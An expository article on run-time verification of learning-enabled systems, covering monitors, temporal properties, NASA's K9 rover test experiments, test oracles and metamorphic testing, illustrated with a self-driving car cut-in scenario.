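# Run-time verification of learning-enabled systems: test generator, system under test and test oracle

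## What run-time verification is and what makes learned behaviour hard to check

Run-time verification checks a system by observing it as it runs. A program called a monitor reads the record of a run and checks whether the system's behaviour met a stated requirement. Engineers first used this method on conventional software, such as the controllers in cars and power plants, and now apply it to vehicles and robots that rely on neural networks. Neural networks are much harder to check because nobody has written down exactly what they should do.

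A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when another car, 15 metres ahead in the next lane and doing 25 metres per second, begins to move into its path. Real self-driving cars do misjudge such situations. In September 2019 the self-driving car company Zoox reported that a backup driver had taken over from one of its test cars in California because of an "incorrect yield estimation for a vehicle cutting into the lane of traffic". *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) bases its experiments on that report.

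Everything the car does from the moment it starts is one run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) treats a run as a possibly infinite sequence of states, of which an observer only ever sees a finite beginning. The recorded part is the trace. The car's trace might include the speed and lane position of each vehicle and the gap between them, recorded ten times a second.

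A property is a precise statement that a trace either satisfies or violates. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague to be one. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned German motorway law into formulas that a computer can evaluate. Under their rule for this case, a car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, but after a cut-in it has 3 seconds, counted from the start of the cut-in, to get that distance back. They define the safe distance as

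$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + v\,t$$

where $v$ and $b$ are the speed and the hardest braking of the car behind, $v_f$ and $b_f$ are those of the car in front, and $t$ is the reaction time of the car behind. The two fractions are stopping distances, so the formula gives the room the follower needs if both cars suddenly brake as hard as they can. With the paper's values (10 m/s² for the self-driving car, 10.5 m/s² for the other, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds) the self-driving car needs about 24 metres. It has 15.

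The monitor's answer, called the verdict, is "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet decided". Suppose the cut-in begins at second 12 of the trace. At second 13 the gap is too short, but the 3 seconds have not run out, so the verdict is "not yet decided". If the car brakes gently from the start, at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, it matches the other car's speed with a gap of 10 metres. The formula requires only 9 metres at equal speeds, so the car has recovered in time, and if it keeps its distance until the recording ends, the trace satisfies the rule. If the car waits two seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² for one second, it ends up 2.5 metres behind the other car. Just after second 15 the verdict becomes "violated", and nothing the car does later can change it. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), makes this kind of uncertainty a central theme of the subject, since a monitor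 can report only what the part of the run seen so far has settled.

The same trace can satisfy one property and violate another. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, requires the car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that the time to collision was long enough. For a speed difference of 5 m/s, the minimum time to collision is about 0.77 seconds, and our car had roughly three. The late braking above passes this test because the cars never touch, but it fails the 3-second rule. The regulation also requires the car to restore its following distance "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking". It doesn't define either condition numerically, so somebody has to choose the numbers before a monitor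 can check this requirement.

A property $\varphi$ defines a set $[\![\varphi]\!]$ of acceptable traces, and the monitor checks whether the observed trace $w$ belongs to that set. Leucker and Schallhart limit run-time verification to this detection step. Other components use the verdict to repair the fault or stop the car.

### Proof, model checking and testing

A proof that a program has a given property covers every run in advance. A person or machine derives the property from the program and from assumptions about its environment. After that, the property needs no further testing.

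Model checking also covers every run, but of a model of the system. A tool explores every state the model can reach and looks for a run that breaks the property. The usual obstacle is the number of states. *A Visual Tradeoff Space for Formal Verification and Validation Techniques* (Drusinsky et al., 2008) gives the example of a single 32-bit integer variable, which has $2^{32}$ states, or more than four billion. A second such variable squares that number. Engineers therefore check a simplified model or one small part of the system, and the real system may behave differently from what they checked.

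Run-time verification is a much smaller problem, since it only involves checking whether one trace is acceptable. Leucker and Schallhart compare the computational complexity of the two problems for non-deterministic finite automata, simple state machines that often stand in for systems and properties. Deciding whether every trace of one machine is also a trace of another is PSPACE-complete, so it has no known efficient solution, whereas deciding whether a machine accepts one given trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can be solved quickly. The monitor also needs no model or source code, because it works on what the real system did. VALU3S's *Test oracle observation at runtime*, a method description for engineers, lists this black-box character among the technique's main strengths.

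Ordinary testing also looks at a limited number of runs. A test suite usually pairs each input with an expected output, such as 9 with 3 for a square-root function. For the cut-in, this would mean specifying in advance where the car should be at every moment, even though many responses are acceptable. A property accepts all of them. According to Leucker and Schallhart, run-time verification is closest to a form of testing in which the suite contains only inputs, and something called a test oracle decides whether the resulting behaviour is correct. The remaining differences are mostly habits. Testers tend to write their oracles directly, whereas researchers in run-time verification generate monitors from a formal specification. Testers also try to choose inputs that exercise the whole system, which the run-time verification literature of that time rarely did.

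A run-time verification verdict covers only the runs that happened. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from recordings of ordinary German motorway traffic, with several seconds of driving for each. About 63% kept the safe distance and about 37% obeyed every rule tested. All of them obeyed the rule on forming an emergency lane in congestion, but this result is worth very little because the recordings contained no situation that called for one. A single violation is enough to show that a system can break a rule, but we can't tell from satisfied traces, even a long series of them, what the system would do in a situation that never came up.

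When more than a third of ordinary drivers fail the safe-distance rule, the monitor can't show whether they are driving dangerously or the formula is stricter than the law that courts apply. Drusinsky and his co-authors call it futile to verify a system against invalid requirements, however efficient the technique, and this applies to proofs as well as monitors.

### Logs and live runs

A monitor can check a log after the run ends (offline monitoring) or check the run as it happens (online monitoring). Maierhofer and colleagues worked offline with complete recordings, so they could examine any moment in any order, without a deadline. However, their analysis came too late to help the drivers in the recordings.

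An online monitor receives one measurement at a time and must process them as they arrive. It cannot keep rereading the whole trace, because that would take more and more memory as the run continues, and it must not slow down the system it is watching, which runs on the same computer. The cut-in rule suits these limits well. For each nearby vehicle, the monitor needs only the current gap, the two speeds and the time since the last cut-in began. The benefit of working within these tighter limits is that the verdict arrives while it is still useful. In the late-braking run, the monitor reports the violation to the car with 2.5 metres to spare.

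Both online and offline monitoring can be used before or after a product goes on the market. Katsaros and Nenzi (2023), in *Runtime Verification*, list testing and debugging as uses of run-time verification before deployment, and fault containment and recovery as uses after it. A developer can run an online monitor in a simulator before a car reaches the road, and can check logs from customers' cars offline years later.

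The terminology varies. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a primer, gives runtime monitoring, trace analysis and dynamic analysis as other names for the field. Some authors use "run-time verification" only for monitoring. Drusinsky and his co-authors do this, and they call the combination of monitoring and automatic test generation "execution-based model checking". Bollig uses "run-time verification" broadly, for anything an observer can infer from a run, including whether a hidden fault has occurred. Others extend it to a whole loop, in which a test generator supplies situations, the system under test responds and a test oracle judges the response. In that loop, a monitor is a test oracle that computes its verdict from a trace. The wider sense is useful because a monitor by itself can only check behaviour in situations that happen to occur. If no vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving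 car during a run, the monitor cannot check how the car handles cut-ins.

### Learned components

A learned component is a system component whose behaviour comes from training on data. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) contrasts this with behaviour that engineers express in source code or a specification, and lists four tasks that learned components now perform in autonomous systems: perception, prediction, planning and control. A system with at least one learned component is a learning-enabled system. If our car finds other vehicles by passing camera images through a neural network, the network is the learned component and the car is the learning-enabled system.

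Nobody has a written specification of what that network should compute. Litton and colleagues contrast it with a traffic light. An engineer can state the light's requirement in a line (after yellow comes red), list every state it can be in, and test them all. No such line defines which patterns of pixels are a car. Developers collect labelled images and train the network to reproduce the labels, so those images are the nearest thing to a specification. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, call the missing specification one of the main challenges in designing run-time verification for learned components. They conclude that the field has to shift from checking behaviour against a specification to checking it against data.

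One way around the gap is to state the property for the whole car rather than for the network, as the 3-second rule does, but this helps only to the extent that the trace is accurate. On the road, the trace comes from the car's own sensors and software. If the network fails to detect a car cutting in, the trace contains no cut-in, and the monitor reports no violation before the impact. A monitor in a simulator can use the true positions from the simulation, but on a real road it needs an independent source for the right answer. Researchers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

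There are also far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take $2^{80{,}000}$ different values, while a 32-bit integer, which is already hard for a model checker, can take $2^{32}$. Conventional programs also have enormous input spaces, but a programmer can often reason about many inputs at once, because one branch of the code treats every speed below some limit alike. Neural networks rarely allow this. In an invited paper in Katsaros and Nenzi's volume, Păsăreanu and three co-authors describe networks with thousands to billions of parameters, which can classify an image correctly and then misclassify it after a small change. In their 2023 assessment, formal verification worked only for networks of modest size, and even there its guarantees didn't cover the whole input space. Driving around and waiting for mistakes is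 no substitute, because, as Litton and colleagues point out, a fairly mature self-driving car fails so rarely that testing alone will probably miss the failures that matter.

Conditions change after deployment. A network trained on images of dry summer roads may encounter snow, or a kind of trailer that was not on sale when its developers collected the images. This difference between training data and operating conditions is called a distribution shift, and Păsăreanu et al. note that it degrades the performance of even accurate, well-trained networks. Some systems also keep learning in use, so the system changes as well as its operating conditions, and test results from before release gradually stop describing either.

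Run-time checking has a clear advantage over methods that finish before the system goes into service. Leucker and Schallhart argued in 2008, without learned components in mind, that where no precise description of the environment exists, a proof has to rest on assumptions about it, and a monitor can check during operation whether those assumptions still hold. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) argues that for learning-enabled systems in partly unknown environments, an unconditional proof of safety will probably stay out of reach even if researchers solve every outstanding problem of specification and verification. More powerful provers alone would not overturn that argument, because a proof about a car on the road still needs an accurate description of the road.

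## How the test generator, the system under test and the test oracle work together

In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and several partner institutions built the loop of generator, system and oracle for two pieces of space software. One carried out plans on K9, an experimental planetary rover, and the other responded to faults on a spacecraft. Neither had a learned component, so the researchers could write down what each program should do, and the role of each part of the loop is easy to see.

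*Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis* (Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2003) describes a test harness with four modules. The test input generator produces inputs one at a time. For each input, the property generator produces the properties that the run on that input should satisfy. Instrumentation, usually extra code inserted into the program, makes the program report relevant events, and these reports form a trace. The observer checks the trace against the properties.

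The test input generator is the test generator, and the instrumented program is the system under test. The test oracle consists of the property generator, which works out what should happen, and the observer, which checks whether it did. The boundary between test generator and oracle can also be drawn differently. *Combining Test Case Generation and Runtime Verification* (Artho, Barringer and colleagues, 2005) uses a single program to produce each input along with its properties, which leaves only the observer as the test oracle. Either way, engineers have to write the input and property generators for each application, but they can reuse the instrumentation tool and the observer.

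Two functions are enough to define a correct program. The function $\text{execute}$ takes an input and returns the trace that the program produces on it. The function $\text{translate}$ takes the same input and returns the set of properties for that run. A correct program satisfies

$$\forall i \in \text{Input}.\ \forall \varphi \in \text{translate}(i).\ \text{execute}(i) \models \varphi$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". In words: for every input $i$, and every property $\varphi$ in $\text{translate}(i)$, the trace $\text{execute}(i)$ satisfies $\varphi$.

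Testing falls short of this condition in two ways. First, the generator produces only some of the possible inputs. Second, the formula gives each input exactly one trace, but the rover can produce different traces from the same input. Its controller runs several threads (parts of a program that execute in parallel), and the order in which they reach shared data can change from run to run. One good trace therefore doesn't show that the program is correct even on that input, as Artho and colleagues point out in the 2005 paper.

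### The K9 rover and its two drives

K9's controller is about 35,000 lines of C++. For the first experiments the researchers translated its core into roughly 8,000 lines of Java. The controller reads a plan and carries out the tasks in it, and to leave the rover some freedom, plans give time windows instead of fixed times. The 2005 paper works through a plan with two tasks:

| Task | When it should start | When it should end | How long the drive takes |
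|---|---|---|---|
| drive1 | 1 to 5 seconds after the plan starts | 1 to 30 seconds after its own start | 20 seconds |
| drive2 | After drive1 succeeds | 10 to 16 seconds after its own start | 20 seconds |

The last column is only for testing. No driving takes place during a test, so the plan has to include how long each drive would have taken.

The first drive fits its window. The second needs 20 seconds and has at most 16, so the controller should record it as a failure. The plan as a whole carries a flag called continue-on-failure, so it should still end successfully. (In the 2003 version of the example, drive2 failed for a simpler reason: the testers had marked it with a "fail" flag. The later version is a harder test, because the controller has to notice the overrun itself.)

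From this plan the property generator derives, among others, these eight properties:

1. The plan eventually starts.
2. If the plan starts, it eventually ends successfully.
3. If the plan starts, drive1 starts 1 to 5 seconds later.
4. If drive2 succeeds or fails, the plan eventually ends successfully.
5. If drive1 starts, it either succeeds 1 to 30 seconds later or eventually fails.
6. If drive1 fails, drive2 never starts.
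7. If drive1 succeeds, drive2 eventually starts.
8. If drive2 starts, it eventually fails.

The researchers write these in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. The last one is $\Box(\text{start}(\text{drive2}) \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{fail}(\text{drive2}))$, where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The observer can check such formulas by rewriting each one, after every event, into what must still hold for the rest of the run.

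In a correct run, the plan might start at second 0 and drive1 at second 2. The first drive ends at second 22 and drive2 begins. At second 38, drive2's time window closes with the drive unfinished, so the controller logs a failure and the plan ends. If the controller instead logs a success for drive2 at second 42, the log looks correct on its own because it shows two finished drives. Only a comparison with the plan shows that the second success is an error.

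The plans came from a short Java program, the "universal planner", which can build any plan that the grammar of the plan language allows, up to a chosen size. The researchers added the false assertion that no valid plan exists and ran the model checker Java PathFinder on the program. Every counterexample it found was a new plan to test. The model checker only had to explore the small planning program, not the controller.

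### What the method found and missed

*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes in detail the controlled experiment that produced the 2003 results, which used the Java version of the controller. The researchers put real errors from the project's version history back into the code and gave teams of two 16 hours on each of three successive versions. One team used conventional testing, one used model checking and one used run-time analysis. The code given to these three teams contained ten of the reinserted errors. A fourth team used static analysis, which examines code without running it, but its results aren't comparable because it worked on a different version in C.

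The run-time analysis team had two tools, JPaX and DBRover. JPaX looks for deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, and data races, in which two threads access the same variable at once and at least one of them changes it. It can often infer these from a trace in which nothing went wrong. For example, if one thread takes lock A and then lock B, and another takes B and then A, the order of the locks in the trace shows that the two threads could block each other in another run. DBRover checks traces against temporal formulas.

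JPaX found the data race in all three versions and every deadlock of the A-and-B kind, with no false alarms. It missed the deadlocks that involve Java's wait and notify commands because they contain no cycle of locks. In these deadlocks, a thread sleeps forever because no other thread wakes it. The model checking team found them, but it also spent a lot of time on spurious errors caused by its simplified treatment of time. Conventional testing did worst on concurrency and never found the data race.

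Run-time analysis did best at finding errors in how the controller carried out plans, and Artho and colleagues credit temporal logic for this in the 2003 paper. But Brat and colleagues report that the run-time analysis team found many of these errors by printing what the controller did and reading the output, much as the testing team did, because for small plans this was quicker than writing formulas. DBRover caught some errors that the team had missed when reading the output. The experiment is therefore good evidence for comparing each run with what its own plan requires, but much weaker evidence for using temporal logic to do so. It was also small, with two people per method, and Brat and colleagues don't claim that the results generalise.

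The team said it would have used DBRover more if a program had written the formulas. The testing team had deliberately looked for malformed plans that would confuse the controller, but it missed both errors involving such plans because it hadn't tried them systematically. The researchers' answer to both problems was to generate the plans and formulas automatically, as in the 2005 paper.

The automated version then found an error that nobody had planted. The controller didn't enforce the lower limits on task duration. For example, drive2 should have failed if it finished after 5 seconds, because its window opens at 10 seconds. In one generated test, a formula predicted a failure but the controller reported success. The developers didn't fix the error straight away, and it turned up again during a field test of the rover.

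### Properties for one input and properties for all inputs

The second NASA study used a different kind of oracle. The fault protection system receives reports of symptoms, maps each symptom to a fault and each fault to a response, and carries out the responses one at a time. Some responses can interrupt others, and ground controllers can also send commands. The test generator was a Python program of under 200 lines that generated random sequences of commands. Its users had to tune how often each command appeared, including the one that advances the clock, so that enough responses queued up to interact without overflowing the queue.

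Here Artho and colleagues wrote one fixed set of properties for all inputs, because each command has a defined effect given the current state of the system, whatever other commands the test contains. Knowing the whole sequence in advance would not have made the properties simpler. For K9, it was simpler to generate properties for each plan. A universal version of "drive2 should fail" would have to cover tasks that overrun, tasks that never start, failures that spread to the enclosing block, and flags that stop them from spreading, which would amount to specifying the whole plan language. A property generator only has to work through one plan at a time, much as a compiler works through one program.

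The researchers reported this work while it was still in progress, but they had already found several bugs, including one that was also in the original C version of the software, which had flown on spacecraft. They had based their properties partly on the code itself, which they admit is less than ideal, because an oracle derived from a program will repeat the program's mistakes. But the code was inconsistent in places, and they found some of the bugs while working out which version was right, so monitoring may not account for all of them.

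Fairly weak universal properties can also be useful. Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou (2015), in *Test-Case Generation for Runtime Analysis and Vice-Versa*, monitored AutoResolver, a 65,000-line NASA program that keeps aircraft apart. Their first property is that every conflict should have a resolution. The generator can produce any traffic without anyone having to work out the right manoeuvre, but this property alone can't distinguish a bad manoeuvre from a good one.

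Properties generated for one input can be much more specific than properties that must hold for every input, and they are easy to generate when the input describes what should happen, as a plan does. K9's controller is an interpreter for a plan language, but Artho and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that deciding which properties to generate is much harder for other kinds of program.

### Instrumentation

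An oracle can judge only what the trace contains. Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige (2019) write in *Runtime Monitoring* that the technique requires only a running system with an observable interface. K9's instrumentation reported three kinds of event (start, successful end and failure), each with a name and a time in milliseconds. If the controller did something wrong between the start and end of a drive but then logged a success on time, all eight properties would still hold.

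It can also be hard to decide which point in the code corresponds to an event in a property. In the fault protection study, "a response completes" could have meant several slightly different moments in the program. Tying events closely to the program's inputs and outputs worked best in that study.

The way events are grouped also affects how the monitor measures time. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues monitor a simulated planner for medical evacuations in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026). A single command in this system can make several facts true at once. If the instrumentation reports those facts as successive steps, each one advances the monitor's clock, which makes every time limit in the properties wrong without producing an error message.

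Observation also takes time, and it takes more when the monitored events are frequent. In *Interactive Runtime Verification* (2017), a monitor used a debugger's breakpoints to intercept function calls in a C program. The program took twice as long when the calls were 0.5 milliseconds apart, and less than 5% longer when they were at least 10 milliseconds apart. Both figures fit a fixed delay of about half a millisecond per event. Even with that delay, monitoring would add only 3 milliseconds to the K9 run above, which has six events in 38 seconds.

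Finer-grained observation adds much more overhead. Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026), in *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, tested standard instrumentation that records which parts of a program have run. On one database workload, it made the code 62.5% larger and increased the running time by 147%. These figures are probably near the high end for a monitor, which rarely needs to record so much, and the paper reports overhead close to zero on some workloads. The authors work for companies that sell test tools, and one of those companies sells an alternative to this kind of instrumentation.

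The change in timing can matter more than the delay itself. When several threads share data, a few extra instructions can hide a race in the original program or introduce a new one. If engineers remove the instrumentation after testing, they ship a program with different timing from the one they tested. If they leave it in, every run is slower.

Putting the monitor outside the system can reduce how much it disturbs the system. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) did this for a simulated inspection rover and measured almost no overhead. In *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques*, Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues (2017) place monitoring tools on a spectrum from synchronous to asynchronous. At the synchronous end, the system waits at each event until the monitor has processed it. Fully asynchronous monitoring is faster because the system continues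 without waiting, but the system may already have done something else by the time a verdict arrives.

Many processors can also output a record of the jumps a program makes, with no change to the software. This record sometimes lacks information that is needed. Weiss and colleagues show how a compiler can turn an "if" statement into an instruction without a jump, so the hardware has no record of the decision. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) found no general method for choosing which parts of the hardware to tap to guarantee that everything needed is observable.

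### From testing to operation

On a real mission no test generator chooses the plans. The observer can still run, and so can the instrumentation if the engineers left it in, but some of the properties no longer work.

K9 is a fairly favorable case because its controller still receives the plan in operation. An onboard oracle could read the plan and check that drive1 starts 1 to 5 seconds after the plan does. However, the durations existed only in the tests. In operation, nobody knows in advance that drive2 will take 20 seconds, so the oracle can no longer require it to fail. It can only apply the condition that property 5 sets for drive1, that once the drive has started, it must either succeed within its window or fail.

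This weaker property would still catch the missing lower limit if a drive finished early. But suppose the controller logged a success after 15 seconds while the wheels were still turning. The oracle could catch this in the test because it had the drive's actual duration, 20 seconds. On Mars, it would need a second source of information in the trace, such as a wheel sensor.

An oracle has less information on a real road than in a simulator. In a simulator, a generator that stages a cut-in at second 12 can pass that fact to the oracle, which can then require the car to brake by second 14. On a motorway, the oracle has to recognise the cut-in from the trace. The 3-second rule from German motorway law still works there because it is a universal property that applies whenever a cut-in occurs, whereas "brake by second 14" applies only to the test it was written for.

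Without a generator, nothing ensures that the situations worth checking occur. Property 6 (if drive1 fails, drive2 never starts) holds trivially in every run where drive1 succeeds. A tester can make drive1 fail on the first day, whereas a rover in operation might run for months before drive1 fails and the property is tested. A monitor only observes, which VALU3S lists as a limit of run-time verification unless engineers combine the monitor with test generation or with a mechanism that acts on its verdicts. In operation, a mechanism that acts on verdicts matters more than test generation, because a violation calls for a safe response within seconds rather than a bug report.

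Test results can still help the oracle after deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to set the thresholds of run-time monitors. For example, engineers could simulate cut-ins to find the shortest gap from which a particular car can recover, then set the alarm threshold slightly above it.

### Which parts survive when a component is learned

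The observer does not need to change, because it only reads traces. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by replacing the scripted planner in their simulation with a small language model, Llama 3.2, while keeping the same properties and monitors. The experiment shows that the connection works, but 12 runs per condition are too few to show much about how often such a planner would go wrong.

Engineers have to instrument a learned component by recording its inputs and outputs, e.g. the commands that a planner issues. In K9's code, they could insert a report at the line where a drive starts, but a neural network has no such line.

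The test generator needs a new way to describe inputs because, although a short grammar covers every plan that K9 can receive, nobody has a grammar for every image that a car's camera can receive. One solution is to describe scenes instead of images. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) uses Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a range of possible scenes and how likely each one is. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, picks scenes from that range, runs them in a simulator, checks the resulting trajectories against a specification, and can use the results to choose the next scenes. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) present the same toolkit as a way to go from modelling a system to monitoring it at run time.

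The property generator is affected most, because a photograph, unlike K9's plan, doesn't specify what should happen. This leaves the oracle problem unsolved on a real road, but in a simulator the property generator can use the scene description instead of the pixels.

The generator of Kekatos and colleagues uses a similar method. It produces permitted and forbidden versions of a scenario that differ only in the setting that determines whether the scenario is permitted, so the correct verdict is known in advance. This exposed a fault in the monitor, which refused all 33 legitimate requests to open a channel for sharing patient records. One part of the monitor looked up permissions by destination and another by the name of the partner organisation. The hand-written tests had missed the fault because their forbidden case involved no permission at all, so the monitor correctly refused it even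 though the lookups disagreed.

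## What a test oracle is, and where it can get its answers

Without a plan like K9's, an oracle for a learned component has to get the right answer from another source or check the component's output without it.

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a partial function $D$. Its input is a run $a$, meaning everything the tester did to the system and everything the tester observed. Its output is true if the behaviour was acceptable and false if it wasn't. "Partial" means that $D$ may have no value for some runs. They compare $D$ with an imaginary oracle $G$, the ground truth, which has a value for every run and is always right:

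$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \quad \text{(soundness)} \qquad\qquad G(a) \Rightarrow D(a) \quad \text{(completeness)}$$

A sound oracle accepts only good runs, and a complete oracle accepts every good run. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the corresponding mistakes misses, where a bad run passes, and false alarms, where a good run fails. A full oracle would judge every run without making either mistake, but Barr and colleagues say that this is generally unachievable.

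An oracle for the cut-in might check only whether the two cars touched. Contact means the run was bad, but the car may also have driven badly without contact, as in the late-braking run. An engineer who reads "no contact" as "satisfied" will therefore miss some violations, so it is safer to read it as no verdict. The oracle is then partial, meaning that it gives verdicts on only some runs or properties, but any violation it reports is real if the trace is accurate.

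### From Howden to four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a 1981 survey quoted on the software testing website DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output. His examples included tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the design.

All of these assume that somebody can get the right answer. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs for which nobody can, because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". One example is a program that computes a previously unknown digit of π. Davis and Weyuker proposed checking such a program against a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently for the same task.

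By 2012 there was a large literature on where else an oracle could get its answers. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications into four groups:

| Kind of oracle | Where the answer comes from | Example | Publications, 1978–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal description of correct behaviour | The 3-second rule for cut-ins | 317 |
| Derived | Other versions of the system, other runs, or documentation | A new release should behave like the old one | 245 |
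| Implicit | General knowledge about programs | A crash or deadlock is a fault | 76 |
| Human | A person's judgement | An engineer watches a recording of the drive | 56 |

The last number counts work on coping without an automatic oracle, mostly by reducing the effort that people have to spend on checking.

Implicit oracles take little effort to set up because they work on almost any program, but they don't help much with learned components. A neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian returns an empty list of pedestrians, which is a normal output, rather than crashing.

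People are flexible oracles, but they are slow and make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and infers rules that the program seems to follow. People asked to judge whether each rule was correct misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

### Is an oracle as hard to build as the system?

Weyuker's remark about non-testable programs suggests a general argument against oracles for learned components:

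1. An oracle has to know the right answer in order to judge the system's answer.
2. For a task that a system had to learn from data, finding the right answer is as hard as doing the task.
3. An oracle for that task is therefore as hard to build as the system.

If this is right, run-time verification of learned components has little future, because anyone who could build a reliable oracle for pedestrian detection would use it as the car's pedestrian detector.

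Premise 1 is false for many programs, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. To check that 3 is a square root of 9, we only have to multiply 3 by itself. A planner may have to search thousands of paths to find one that passes between two parked cars, but a checker only has to compare one path with the positions of the cars. Often there is no single right answer. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a crowded space, which can choose between several equally valid paths.

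This works well for planning and control but not for perception, because the only obvious way to check the answer "there is no pedestrian in this image" is to look for a pedestrian.

Hindsight makes it easier to judge both decisions and perception. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, that it may be difficult to choose a good path through rough terrain, but it is easy to tell afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. Because the oracle judges the outcome, it doesn't have to make the decision itself. Similarly, a pedestrian who is a grey smudge at 80 metres may be unmistakable at 20, so an oracle can use the later image to check how the system interpreted the earlier one.

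The verdict comes late, which is a problem on the road but hardly matters in a test. Tate and colleagues also warn that some oracles will always depend on expert observers, and that others won't run in real time on the computer a vehicle can carry.

Moving an oracle into the product can also leave a gap in testing. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787, where a check on the alignment of transponder data became part of the routine that handled misaligned data. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing. As a result, the developers didn't know how often the data was misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

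In a simulator, unlike on a real road, the oracle can look up where the pedestrian is, so premise 2 does not apply. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) used oracles of this kind for simulated robot arms. A neural network called a vision-language-action model controls each arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. For the instruction "pick up the apple", the oracle checks that the apple has risen by at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.

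Such an oracle needs no vision, but somebody has to define success for every task, and people can phrase the same task in many ways. It also passes runs where the arm bumps into other objects on the way to the apple.

An oracle can also check only conditions that every right answer must meet, without knowing the right answer itself. If $N$ is such a necessary condition, then $G(a) \Rightarrow N(a)$, so a run that breaks $N$ is certainly bad, and the oracle gives no verdict on a run that meets $N$. For example, an engineer can require that the car not touch another vehicle without knowing how the car should have steered.

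So the argument holds only for an oracle that must meet very strict requirements. An oracle that judged a pedestrian detector correctly on every image, on a real road and in time to act, would itself be an excellent pedestrian detector. Practical oracles judge fewer runs, judge them later, or work in settings where the correct answers are recorded.

### A partial oracle for a car

Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman tested necessary conditions on an automotive system in *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing* (2014). The system under test was an adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. They had limited access to its source code, so their monitor ran outside the system and used only the messages that the car's computers already sent each other over the internal network.

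The monitor checked a short list of safety rules. One rule was that if the headway, the time gap to the vehicle in front, became too short, the car had to restore it within a set time. A full oracle would also have to specify how hard the car should brake or accelerate at every moment. The rules don't specify this, and they would apply in the same way if a neural network controlled the car.

The researchers ran the monitor on a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, which connects real vehicle electronics to a simulated car, and on logs from a prototype vehicle. Ordinary driving doesn't test safety rules much, so they also injected faults by putting abnormal values into the messages the controller received. The monitor found violations of critical properties, which shows that a few simple rules and an existing network connection can be enough for a useful oracle.

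Deciding what a violation meant was harder. The messages showed only part of the system's state, so the rules had to approximate the controller's intended action. Suppose a rule forbids the cruise control from accelerating when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. A brief rise in requested engine torque may be a harmless fluctuation or the start of a dangerous acceleration. A strict rule gives a false alarm for the fluctuation. If the engineers loosen the rule to ignore brief rises, it may miss the start of a dangerous acceleration.

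Sudden changes of mode caused another kind of false alarm. When the radar has been tracking nothing and then picks up a vehicle 40 metres ahead, the recorded distance jumps in a single step. A rule that uses the rate of change would treat the jump as an impossibly fast movement. The monitor therefore has to warm up after each such change, waiting until it has enough new measurements to compute a sensible rate. A cut-in is one of these changes, so the rule is inactive at a moment when the driver most needs it.

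The study also found that differences between the simulator and the real vehicle complicated testing. Rule thresholds that suit clean simulated signals may not suit a real car's noisier ones.

### Changed inputs with a known effect

Derived oracles can avoid the right answer altogether by comparing two answers. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a particular way. For a program $f$ that computes sines, a tester who knows no values of the sine function can still check that $f(x)$ equals $f(x + 2\pi)$. In the notation of Yousefizadeh and colleagues, a relation has the form

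$$ir(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow or(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

where $ir$ describes how the two inputs are related and $or$ how the two outputs should be.

This is useful for images because we often know what a change should do even when we don't know what the image contains. If a program looks for lesions in a medical scan and a tester attaches an unrelated piece of image to the edge, the program should still find every lesion it found before.

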